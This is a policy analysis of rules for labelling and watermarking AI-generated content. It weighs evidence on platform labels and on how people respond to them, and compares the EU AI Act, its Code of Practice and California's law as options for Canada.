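In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

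The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test with a worse result. Reporters used OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to make a clip, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube added a notice, which viewers had to open the description to see. It called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. All eight platforms removed the record. One video can't establish a failure rate, but the platforms could have used the record to identify OpenAI as the source.

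Indicator repeated its test in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test, and YouTube may have improved again since introducing automatic detection in May.

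Meta's AI tool identifies its images as AI-generated in a standard metadata field, but IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube weren't checking that field. This explains some of the failures. Instagram recognized some images the other three missed. The Canadian government could help by supporting common technical standards, one of the options in its consultation.

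AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, examined existing posts that users would find in search results. Only about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery had labels. On Instagram the share was 23%, but the sample was just 13 posts. AI Forensics also found that TikTok users often disclosed AI use in a long list of hashtags, where few viewers would see it.

Platforms probably do worse with people who want to deceive. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings supposedly in Haifa, which got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta neither reviewed it nor added a label, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found that a video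 like this got a label only if the user disclosed the use of AI or if someone referred the case to Meta's policy team, and such referrals were rare. It decided that Meta should have applied its stronger "High Risk AI" label. Bill C-34's labelling duty would help in such cases only if the regulations required platforms to look for fakes themselves.

### Do people notice them?

Facebook displayed its AI label more than 380 billion times over 29 days in October 2024, and users clicked on it or took some other action about 26 million times, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). That is about seven actions per 100,000 displays. Instagram displayed the label more than a trillion times, with about six actions per 100,000 displays.

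People can notice a label without clicking on it, so these figures don't show how many viewers missed it. But hardly anyone looked beyond the first notice, which is discouraging for the layered disclosures the government is considering. A notice that exists only in a menu will probably reach even fewer people.

Lockhart and Tessono (2025) describe the most relevant experiment for Canada in *Human or AI?*, a report by the Dais, a Toronto think tank. In late 2024, they showed 2,472 residents of Canada a mock Facebook feed in which AI-generated posts had various kinds of labels. Small labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted the posts or would share them. Only a full-screen notice, which hid the post until the viewer dismissed it, significantly reduced exposure to AI content, and none of the platforms was using one.

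People probably wouldn't tolerate a full-screen notice on every AI-retouched holiday photo, but they might accept one on a realistic fake about an evacuation or a vote. The full-screen notice, the most effective label in this experiment, is therefore practical only if the government chooses its narrower aim of helping people spot content that misrepresents reality.

The government also worries that people will stop noticing labels if they are everywhere. This risk is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. Meta's low click rates are consistent with it, but they don't show that people paid more attention when labels were rarer. The experiments described below can't settle the question, because most took participants about ten minutes or less. A better test would vary how often different groups of users see labels over several months. Platforms could easily run one, and a regulator could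 ask them to publish the results.

### What a label does to belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two American experiments that tested labels on social media posts with AI-generated images. The labels lowered belief in a post's main claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of 0.25 would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 40th percentile. The labels had a smaller effect on whether people said they would share the post, lowering it by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. *From AI labels to trust* similarly reports that labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on people's willingness to share them.

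A label that makes people believe a post less helps only if the post is false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they assumed that AI had done all the work. A journalist who discloses that she used AI could therefore lose readers' trust even if she rewrote the draft and checked every fact.

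*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts. Half the posts had real photographs and half had AI images, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false claims. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw a set in which a third of the posts were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

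The groups with labels were slightly better at rejecting false claims paired with AI images (84.9% correct, compared with 82.1% without labels). But they also rejected more true claims paired with AI images and believed more false claims paired with real photographs. Participants seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it described only the picture.

The researchers measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones with this formula:

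d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Each participant's score is the share of true claims they believed minus the share of false claims they believed, after each share is converted into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

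That result depends partly on the mix of posts. If most of the realistic AI images in someone's feed accompany false claims, distrusting them all will lead to fewer mistakes than it did in the experiment. The false story about Mark Carney and Jeffrey Epstein carried the opposite danger, because labels on the fake pictures could have made posts that told the story with genuine photos more convincing.

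Participants kept following the labels even when a third of the labels were wrong. In focus groups beforehand, many people had said that seeing mistakes would make them lose confidence in the labels. If people don't discount unreliable labels, a detector's false alarms will lead them to doubt true stories.

Labels may matter less for written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly 95% of those told who wrote the message believed the label, but the label had no significant effect on how much the message changed their minds, how accurate they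 thought it was, or whether they would share it.

That seems a reasonable response, because the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. A photo of a fire, however, is evidence of a fire only if someone photographed a real one. For text, a label is probably most useful when the author claims to have experienced something, as in a restaurant review, since a chatbot has never eaten at the restaurant.

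### Does the wording matter?

A label can describe how a picture was made ("AI-generated") or warn that it may deceive people ("misleading"). Lockhart and Tessono summarize research by Epstein and colleagues (2023), who tested nine terms in five countries. People understood "AI-generated" as a description of how content was made, but it didn't prompt them to consider whether the content was true. "Deepfake" and "manipulated" suggested to them that the content was misleading. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that both types of label reduce belief in misleading posts, but that warnings discourage sharing more.

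The label's wording depends on which of its two aims the government chooses. A platform can add "AI-generated" automatically when its software finds a SynthID watermark. A "misleading" label requires somebody to examine the picture and the claims made about it in the post, because a watermark doesn't show whether a picture is deceptive. That review takes longer, and wrongly labelling a post "misleading" is a more serious accusation than wrongly labelling it "AI-generated".

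Explaining why someone used AI can also help a little. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when told that the images protected someone's privacy than when told that they saved money. People still trusted news organizations less for using AI images than for using photographs.

### Do people trust what has no label?

The government also worries that people will assume unlabelled content is authentic. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in fact-checking, which they named the "implied truth effect". Warnings on some false stories could make people more inclined to believe stories without a warning.

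In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether AI labels do the same. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with genuine news photos and half with AI-made or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. The others saw either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" labels on three of the six AI images. Participants then judged whether each event had happened.

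Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by roughly 0.05 standard deviations. The government is therefore right about the risk, but the effect in this experiment was small.

The increased belief in unlabelled fakes could still add up on a platform that labels very few of them. On these figures, labelling one fake reduces belief in it by about as much as labels increase belief in five unlabelled fakes combined. A platform would then have to label more than about one fake in six for its labels to do more good than harm. Instagram labelled one in seven in Indicator's second test. This calculation is rough, because labels may affect unlabelled posts less when people rarely see them, and it leaves out the benefit of greater trust in genuine photos. But it suggests that poor coverage is a bigger problem than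 labelling itself. A law that required labels, with no check on how many fakes the platforms caught, could do more harm than good.

### Does a fake still persuade people who know it is fake?

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings that viewers could not miss. They made videos in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe and a fictional vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The table shows how many participants thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

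| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In a comparison group, background noise drowned out the official's confession, and only 10.4% thought he was guilty because of the video. With that group as the baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence.

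Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the people who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have been playing along with the story, as people do when they call a film character guilty. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people in each.

A larger study reduces the second concern. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people in Britain a fictional account of a hit-and-run. Some then saw a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician. A warning that the video was a suspected deepfake and probably false made people much less likely to blame the politician, but they still blamed him more than people who had never seen the video did.

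This matters for fakes that accuse somebody. If a deepfake shows a candidate confessing to a crime three days before a vote, an accurate label may leave a good part of the damage in place. Removing the video would protect the candidate better, but platforms would need to be very sure it was fake. The table also shows that a mistaken label can help a guilty official. When the researchers falsely described the official's real confession as a deepfake, the share of people who found him guilty because of it fell from about 90% to 66%.

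### Can people learn to spot fakes themselves?

People's ability to recognize deepfakes without help varies a great deal with video quality. Reviewing earlier research, Clark and Lewandowsky note that groups of people have outperformed detection software on some videos but do badly on harder ones, especially when watching on a phone. People also tend to overestimate their ability, and they are less likely to notice a fake when they agree with it. Lockhart and Tessono cite a 2022 study by Lewis and colleagues in which only 11% of participants detected a deepfake without a label, and only 22% did with one.

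In Lockhart and Tessono's own survey, 47% of Canadian residents said they saw deepfakes at least once a week. Their answers can't include deepfakes they mistook for real content. Residents over 60 were more often unsure whether content was real, which is worrying because older people have suffered some of the largest known losses to deepfake investment scams.

The government offers literacy programmes as a complement to labels, but the evidence for teaching people about deepfakes is mixed. In an Italian study by Iacobucci and colleagues (2021), which Lockhart and Tessono describe, participants read a definition of deepfakes and an explanation of the threat before watching a video. Correct identification rose by 28%, and willingness to share fell by 57%. Clark and Lewandowsky found other studies in which general lessons made people less willing to share deepfakes or less influenced by them.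 But they also found some in which educational warnings didn't protect people from deception and made them distrust genuine videos or online news in general.

Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning also weakened participants' belief in both the fake confession and the real one, and it didn't make them any more likely to identify the deepfake as fake. They recommend avoiding such warnings. That advice makes sense for a notice on a social network, but results from a brief warning are weak evidence about courses in which people practise checking sources. The Government of Canada lists organizations that have paid for literacy work but reports no results from it.

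Programmes that teach people to look for strange hands or mismatched lips will also become less useful as AI systems stop making those mistakes. Many people already rely on such clues. In the experiment with the influencer, of the 30 people who were warned about the deepfake and agreed that it was fake, only six mentioned the warning as a reason, while 24 pointed to something in the video. It would be better to teach people to check the official fire map when they see an alarming wildfire picture, whether or not the picture has a label.

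## What does the European Union require?

The European Union requires AI companies to mark nearly everything their systems generate. It also requires organizations and professionals to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text. Both duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, a law the EU adopted in 2024 that applies directly in all 27 member countries. The duties took effect on August 2, 2026, ten days after Canada opened its consultation.

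In effect, the EU has adopted both aims in Canada's discussion paper. Software should be able to recognize almost any AI-generated content, but people need to see a notice only on the kinds most likely to mislead them.

Some Canadian companies already have to comply, because the Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU even if they have no office there, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A Toronto company that sells an image generator to customers in Paris must mark the images it generates for them, even if Canada does not require it.

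### Who has to do what

The Act uses "deployer" differently from Canada's discussion paper. In the Canadian paper, a deployer is a company that builds AI into a product, such as the one behind the condo seller's photo app. Under the Act, that company is a "provider", and so are companies that offer chatbots and image generators. A "deployer" under the Act is anyone who uses an AI system professionally, such as a real estate agent who uses the app to add furniture to photos. The Act therefore requires AI companies to mark content and professional users to disclose it.

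#### Marking

AI companies must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, taking into account the cost of marking and the type of content. The requirement covers even content that could not fool anyone, such as a cartoon dragon.

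The rules make an exception for AI that only helps with standard editing, or that doesn't substantially change the material the user supplied or its meaning. Brightening the condo's living room probably falls within it. Painting out the water stain changes very few pixels, but it changes what a buyer would conclude about the ceiling, so the app should probably mark the result. Whether an edit substantially changes the picture or its meaning is a better test than how much of the picture AI produced.

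#### Disclosing deepfakes

Professional users must disclose deepfakes by the time people first see or hear them. Under the Act, a deepfake is a picture, recording or video that AI made or altered, that resembles existing "persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that a person would wrongly take to be genuine or true. Bill C-34 has almost the same list but also covers fakes made without AI. The Canadian minister's video of the CN Tower taking off probably wouldn't need a notice under either definition.

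Content can count as a deepfake even if the person who publishes it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, took this view in draft guidelines in May. The Commission published the final guidelines on July 20, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes their approach to deepfakes as strict. Lewis Silkin's *The new AI labelling rules for deployers in the advertising supply chain* (2026) says the definition of a deepfake will probably cover much AI-generated advertising. A European regulator could well consider the real estate agent's picture of a furnished living room a deepfake, even if she added only a sofa.

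The rule is lighter for a deepfake that is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. Artists and satirists still have to disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film could presumably do this in its credits. Disclosure is harder for a satirical clip on a social network, because people will share the clip without whatever came before or after it.

#### Disclosing text

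Professional users must also disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. An automated news site with no editor would need a notice, unlike a newspaper whose editors check its AI drafts. Lewis Silkin notes that routine advertising copy generally falls outside the rule, unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The fake product reviews that worry the Canadian government may therefore need no visible notice in the EU.

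The exception for human review applies only to text, so an editor who approves a deepfake still has to disclose it. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) conflates the duties for text and deepfakes, wrongly implying that review also exempts deepfakes.

The marking and disclosure requirements both exempt uses that the law authorizes to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. For example, police with legal authority to use a cloned voice in an undercover operation would not have to disclose that the voice is cloned.

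The Canadian government listed four borderline cases of AI use. The Act would probably treat them as follows.

| Case | Must the AI company mark it? | Must the professional user disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone photo with automatic AI processing | No, if this is only standard editing | No |
| Article drafted with AI, then rewritten by a journalist | Yes, when the AI writes the draft | No, if the publisher takes editorial responsibility |
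| Real photo altered by a designer with AI tools | Yes, unless the changes are minor | Yes, if the result falsely seems authentic |
| Song with an AI-generated backing track | Yes, when the AI generates the track | No, unless it passes for a real performer |

#### Private individuals and platforms

Private individuals have no duty to disclose, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who posts a fake wildfire picture for fun can do so without a notice, although the company whose AI made it should have marked it. The condo seller is probably exempt too, but his real estate agent is not. This sensibly limits how far a regulator reaches into ordinary life, but a private person's fake can mislead as many people as a company's.

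Article 50 also doesn't require social networks to label what their users post. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, points out that the rules concentrate on creating content rather than sharing it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, and it lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure.

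Unlike the European Union, Bill C-34 puts its labelling duty on social media services alone, so Canadian platforms may find no marks to read. In Europe, viewers may never see a notice if a platform ignores the marks.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The EU gave companies four extra months to comply with the marking duty for AI systems on the market before August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, moved the deadline for these systems to December 2, 2026. The Commission had first proposed February 2, 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The final amendments took effect on July 27, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports, six days before the original deadline.

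New systems had to mark their output from August 2, and professional users had to start disclosing on the same day, because the extension applied to neither. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI transparency rules* explains that a deepfake image, recording or video made before August 2 needs no notice, even if someone republishes it later. For text, the publication date counts, so an article that AI wrote in July may need a notice if it was first published in August.

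Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for smaller ones. A company with €100 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, and a small firm with €10 million up to €300,000.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with a few exceptions. That should include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms, which should include Grok's account on X. National authorities handle most other cases, including a photo app that runs on another company's model and the real estate agent who uses it.

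The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office strong powers to check what companies tell it. Its officials can inspect a company's premises, order the company to explain an AI system and provide access to it, and impose daily penalties if the company refuses. These powers should let the AI Office confirm a text watermark, which Desyatirikov could not do from outside. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on fines and on commitments that companies make to settle a case, so Canadians will be able to see how it interprets the rules.

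#### A ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes

The same amendments address sexual deepfakes with a ban rather than a labelling requirement. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not offer AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable, adequate safeguards.

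That second part closely fits the Grok episode, in which people misused a general editing tool. Canada's Bill C-16 targets people who share such images, not the companies whose tools make them. The European ban is narrower in one respect, because it leaves out partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts, whereas the Canadian offence covers "nearly nude" images.

### The Code of Practice

A voluntary code of practice describes which marking techniques to use and what a notice should look like, which Article 50 doesn't specify. The AI Office appointed six independent experts to write the code, and they consulted more than 187 participants over three rounds, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The work began in September 2025, and the Commission published the final version on June 10, 2026, less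 than eight weeks before the rules took effect.

AI companies that sign the code agree to use two layers of marking. IPTC (2026) describes the first as signed and time-stamped metadata showing whether AI generated or altered the content, and the second as a hidden watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the metadata criteria. Companies may also choose to keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems generate.

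The code encourages companies to add further details about a file's history, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If privacy-sensitive details are strictly necessary or a user asks for them, the company should preferably store them separately from the notice about AI. Canada could use the same separation to protect creators' privacy.

Signatories must also give the public a free way to check content for their marks. They can publish a specification for others to build into their software, or offer software or an online service. By February 2, 2027, they must make their detectors work together, either through a common standard that sends each query to the right detector or through a public sign in the content showing which one to use. Otherwise, a newspaper editor with a suspicious picture might have to try one company's detector after another.

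The code requires signatories to preserve existing metadata marks, as far as they can, when their AI systems transform someone else's content. They must also forbid their customers from deliberately removing the marks. But the requirement to preserve marks applies only to AI systems, so a signatory that also runs a social network could keep them when its AI tool edits a picture and still remove them when a user uploads one. This is a serious gap, because all the platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the marks from an AI video.

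#### A common icon

The code describes where and how professional users should show a notice. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories can use an icon or a label, but people must be able to notice it immediately under normal conditions. The notice should be part of the content itself unless the interface can display it on top. A notice inside a picture will remain in a screenshot, unlike a caption.

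The EU offers a free icon in three variants, though nobody has to use it. A common icon should be easier to learn than a different one on every website. It may still have little effect on what people believe, as with the small labels in Lockhart and Tessono's experiment.

News organizations that sign can mostly rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the text exception. Other signatories need a policy for human review and someone who takes editorial responsibility. Much will depend on how thorough that review is, because a publisher could have one employee glance at hundreds of AI-written articles a day and claim that a person had checked them all.

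#### Is the Canadian account of the drafts right?

The Government of Canada's discussion paper reports that marking and labelling requirements in an early draft of the code were "removed or streamlined" after complaints about the compliance burden. It presents this as evidence that the debate over which companies should be responsible for transparency is unsettled.

The code became less demanding in some respects. An early draft expected developers of generative models to build marking into their models, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. This would have helped smaller companies that build apps on those models. The Commission now stresses that the legal duty falls only on companies that provide AI systems, and it invites model developers to sign if they want to help. The European Commission (2025) also sought advice in the first draft on shared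 checking tools that would combine several companies' detectors. The final code lets each company run its own, provided they work together by February.

Limited access to technology, as well as cost, was a reason for a lighter code. In the second draft, the European Commission (2026) described a label that people could open to see what AI had changed, and noted research suggesting that it could increase trust. The drafters postponed this label because the technology would not be available to all professional users in time, and they proposed a simple voluntary icon first. The layered disclosures in Canada's discussion paper would face the same difficulty.

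The Canadian account is fair but incomplete, and it could make readers think the EU retreated further than it did. The final code includes two layers of marking and free detectors. The code was always voluntary, so removing a measure from it did not change the law. The drafting also did not reopen the main question of responsibility, which the Act settled in 2024 by requiring AI companies to mark content and professional users to disclose it. Only the treatment of model developers really supports the government's point.

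### Who has signed, and are they complying?

The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and new companies. Its updated list has 95 signatories for the marking section and 192 for the labelling section, with some organizations signing both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere all signed the marking section. The labelling section's signatories are more varied and include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and a number of Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

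Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list of signatories. They must still obey Article 50 where it applies to them, but they may have to show their compliance in another way. The Commission has judged the code adequate and plans to focus on whether signatories keep their promises. But the European Parliament and Council state in the amendments that such codes give no presumption of conformity, so signing doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law.

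Even the companies that signed had reservations. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports that Meta warned against a growing number of labels "overwhelming people" and that Google worried about added regulatory complexity. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but its concern is reasonable if regulators define deepfakes so broadly that most advertisements need a label.

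The final marking deadline passed on December 2, and by December 5 there was little evidence on how well companies were complying. The clearest sign of progress is that Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to watermark text.

Both companies launched their text detectors with restricted access. The restrictions may make the watermarks harder to defeat, but they are hard to reconcile with the code's commitment to free checks for the public.

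Repeating Indicator's tests in 2027 would show whether the European rules have led platforms to label more AI content. Comparing what users see in Europe with what they see in Canada would be particularly useful.

### Should Canada copy the rules?

In August 2026, Global News published *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* Two Canadian contributions to the consultation suggest a more selective approach.

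Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, calls for a new law but with different priorities. It would require AI companies to publish their policies on safety and on escalating dangerous cases, disclose which works they used for training, and report each year on government demands for user data. Marking AI-generated content is not one of these three requirements, although Geist argues that Bill C-34's labelling duty doesn't fully address synthetic content that can mislead people.

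The European Union requires visible notices only on deepfakes and some published text. CBA National reported in October that the Canadian Bar Association prefers a risk-based approach over labelling every use of AI. That preference is therefore less of an objection to the EU rules than it may seem.

The best argument for copying the marking duty is that companies already marking pictures for people in France could do the same for people in Quebec at little extra cost. But Canadians can't count on companies to do this voluntarily. Anthropic chose to watermark Claude's text worldwide, while OpenAI limited ChatGPT's automatic watermark to the EU. A Canadian marking duty would also give platforms marks to look for if Bill C-34 passes.

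However, European-style marks and notices would have done little about investment scams and sexual deepfakes, the worst cases in Canada. If Canada waits until the end of 2027, it should know whether the detectors work together and whether the AI Office has fined anyone. But waiting would leave Canadian platforms with fewer marks to read for another year or more.

The case for copying the disclosure rules is weaker. They don't apply to private individuals, and they could require notices on harmless advertisements while a convincing fake from an anonymous account goes unlabelled. Bill C-34 would at least make platforms responsible for some of those fakes, whoever posted them.

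If Canada adopts a marking duty, it could accept compliance with the EU code as compliance with Canadian law. That would spare companies a second set of technical requirements and partly answer the government's question about how to fit federal measures with foreign ones. But Canada would need to decide for itself how to treat small businesses. A three-person company in Halifax that builds an app on someone else's image model may be unable to develop a watermark, so it should be allowed to rely on one supplied by the model's developer.

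## What do California, South Korea and China require?

The Government of Canada groups California, South Korea and China with the European Union as places that require AI companies to help people identify AI-generated content. That description fits South Korea's law, but it is incomplete for California and China. California will also impose duties on large platforms from January 2027 and on makers of cameras and phones from 2028. China already imposes duties on platforms, app stores and ordinary users.

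| | California | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | AI companies; platforms and model download sites from 2027; camera and phone makers from 2028 | AI companies | AI companies, platforms, app stores and users |
| Content | Images, video and audio | Text, images, video and audio | Text, images, video, audio and virtual scenes |
| Visible notice | None from AI companies; platforms must display provenance from 2027 | On deepfakes; optional on other content | On content that could confuse the public |
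| Hidden mark | Always | An alternative to a visible notice, except on deepfakes | Always |
| Penalty | US$5,000 per violation, counted daily | Up to 30 million won | Set by other laws |
| Start | August 2, 2026 | January 22, 2026 | September 1, 2025 |

### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024 and has amended it repeatedly since. The act was originally due to take effect on January 1, 2026. In October 2025 a second bill, AB 853, postponed the start to August 2, 2026, and added the duties for platforms and device makers, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). A news release from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), gives the date as August 1, but the statute sets it as August 2.

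On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed two more bills. SB 1000 rewrote AI companies' duties, effective immediately, and AB 2713 revised platforms' duties, which had not yet taken effect. Canada's consultation had closed a week earlier, so any submission that recommended copying California's rule that AI companies must offer users a visible label was made before California repealed that rule.

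#### The hidden mark

The Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Until September, it covered only systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. A student who puts a small image generator online now has the same basic duties as OpenAI. The Act also used to exempt services offering only their own films, television or video games, but Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that only the video game exemption remains.

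AI companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, as far as this is technically feasible. There is no such duty for text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out, so the Act does nothing about fake product reviews. According to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the mark must provide the following details, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

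- the company's name
- the AI system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and follow or work with widely recognized industry standards. C2PA metadata can hold all these details, but a screenshot removes it, so many companies will probably need a hidden watermark as well.

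California exempts a fixed list of minor changes from marking, including adjusting brightness or colour, sharpening, resizing, cropping and removing background noise from a recording. A phone that only brightens a picture with AI doesn't have to mark it. The condo seller's app would have to mark the living room picture whether it added a sofa or removed the water stain, because neither change is on the list.

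Engineers will find a list easier to follow than the European test of whether an edit substantially changes a picture or its meaning. But a list can exempt edits that change the meaning. For example, using AI to crop a protest photo so that it no longer shows who threw the first punch would count as a minor edit under the Act. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, asked legislators to reconsider the exemption, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June analysis of SB 1000 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

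#### The free checking tool

Each AI company must also offer the public a free tool that checks images, video and audio for the company's marks. People must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and other software must be able to use the tool without going through the company's website. A newspaper could therefore build the check into the system its editors already use.

Canada's voluntary code already calls for developers to provide a free detection method, and California's SB 1000 is an example of what a binding version might contain. It also addresses the burden on small firms and the risk of misuse, both of which Canada would face. A company can meet the duty by directing people to someone else's tool, so a three-person firm doesn't have to build its own. The tool must be public, but a company can reasonably limit access to prevent malicious use or protect its system's security. That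 seems a fair compromise between secrecy and access, provided that regulators don't let companies use the exception to shut out the public generally.

To protect privacy, the Act bars the tool from displaying personal information found in a file unless the person concerned agreed to include it after being warned that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation. Companies also can't demand more personal information than they strictly need before letting someone use the tool. The unique identifier is still a privacy weakness, as it is in C2PA records.

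Each company's verification tool only has to recognize that company's own content, and a file without a mark may come from a company that ignores the law. Becker, who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, overstated what the tools can do when he told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that anyone would be able to use one to determine whether a file was AI-generated.

A positive result can mislead people too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how someone could run a genuine video through an AI system and get back the same video with a watermark. A person embarrassed by real footage could then circulate the marked copy as proof that the footage was fake. The requirement to say whether AI created or altered the content should help a little, since an accurate mark would label the copy as altered. A signed record from the camera that shot the original video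 would help more.

#### Why California dropped the visible label

For its first eight weeks, the Act also required AI companies to offer users a visible label for their images, video and audio. Becker argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect. The legislature added a finding that people lose trust when a visible label and the hidden data conflict. TechNet, a technology industry group, called visible labelling unfeasible.

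The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for people to see where something came from. It is right that ordinary viewers don't run detectors. Becker's concern about unlabelled content is also less serious than it sounds, because that effect was small in Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's experiment with German Instagram users.

California still lost little by dropping the rule, because users could choose whether to add the label. The condo seller might have added it, but someone making a fake investment video would not have. Under the current law, Californians will depend on platforms to make the hidden marks visible.

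#### When the AI voice is a person's own

Some people with ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voice tools to speak. Disability Rights California, an advocacy organization, warned legislators that marking this speech as AI-generated would misrepresent a person's own words as synthetic and might reveal a disability. It suggested exempting these audio tools. Becker worried that other companies would exploit an outright exemption.

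The final law exempts AI systems designed primarily as assistive technology until January 1, 2029. A company that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation. After that date, the tools must mark their output and state in the mark whether the system was designed primarily as assistive technology. The mark would stop people from mistaking a user's synthetic speech for an ordinary deepfake, but it could also reveal the speaker's disability to anyone who checks the file, as Disability Rights California feared. Canada's discussion paper gives no example of speech in which the words are the person's and only the sound comes from AI.

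#### Platforms, download sites and cameras

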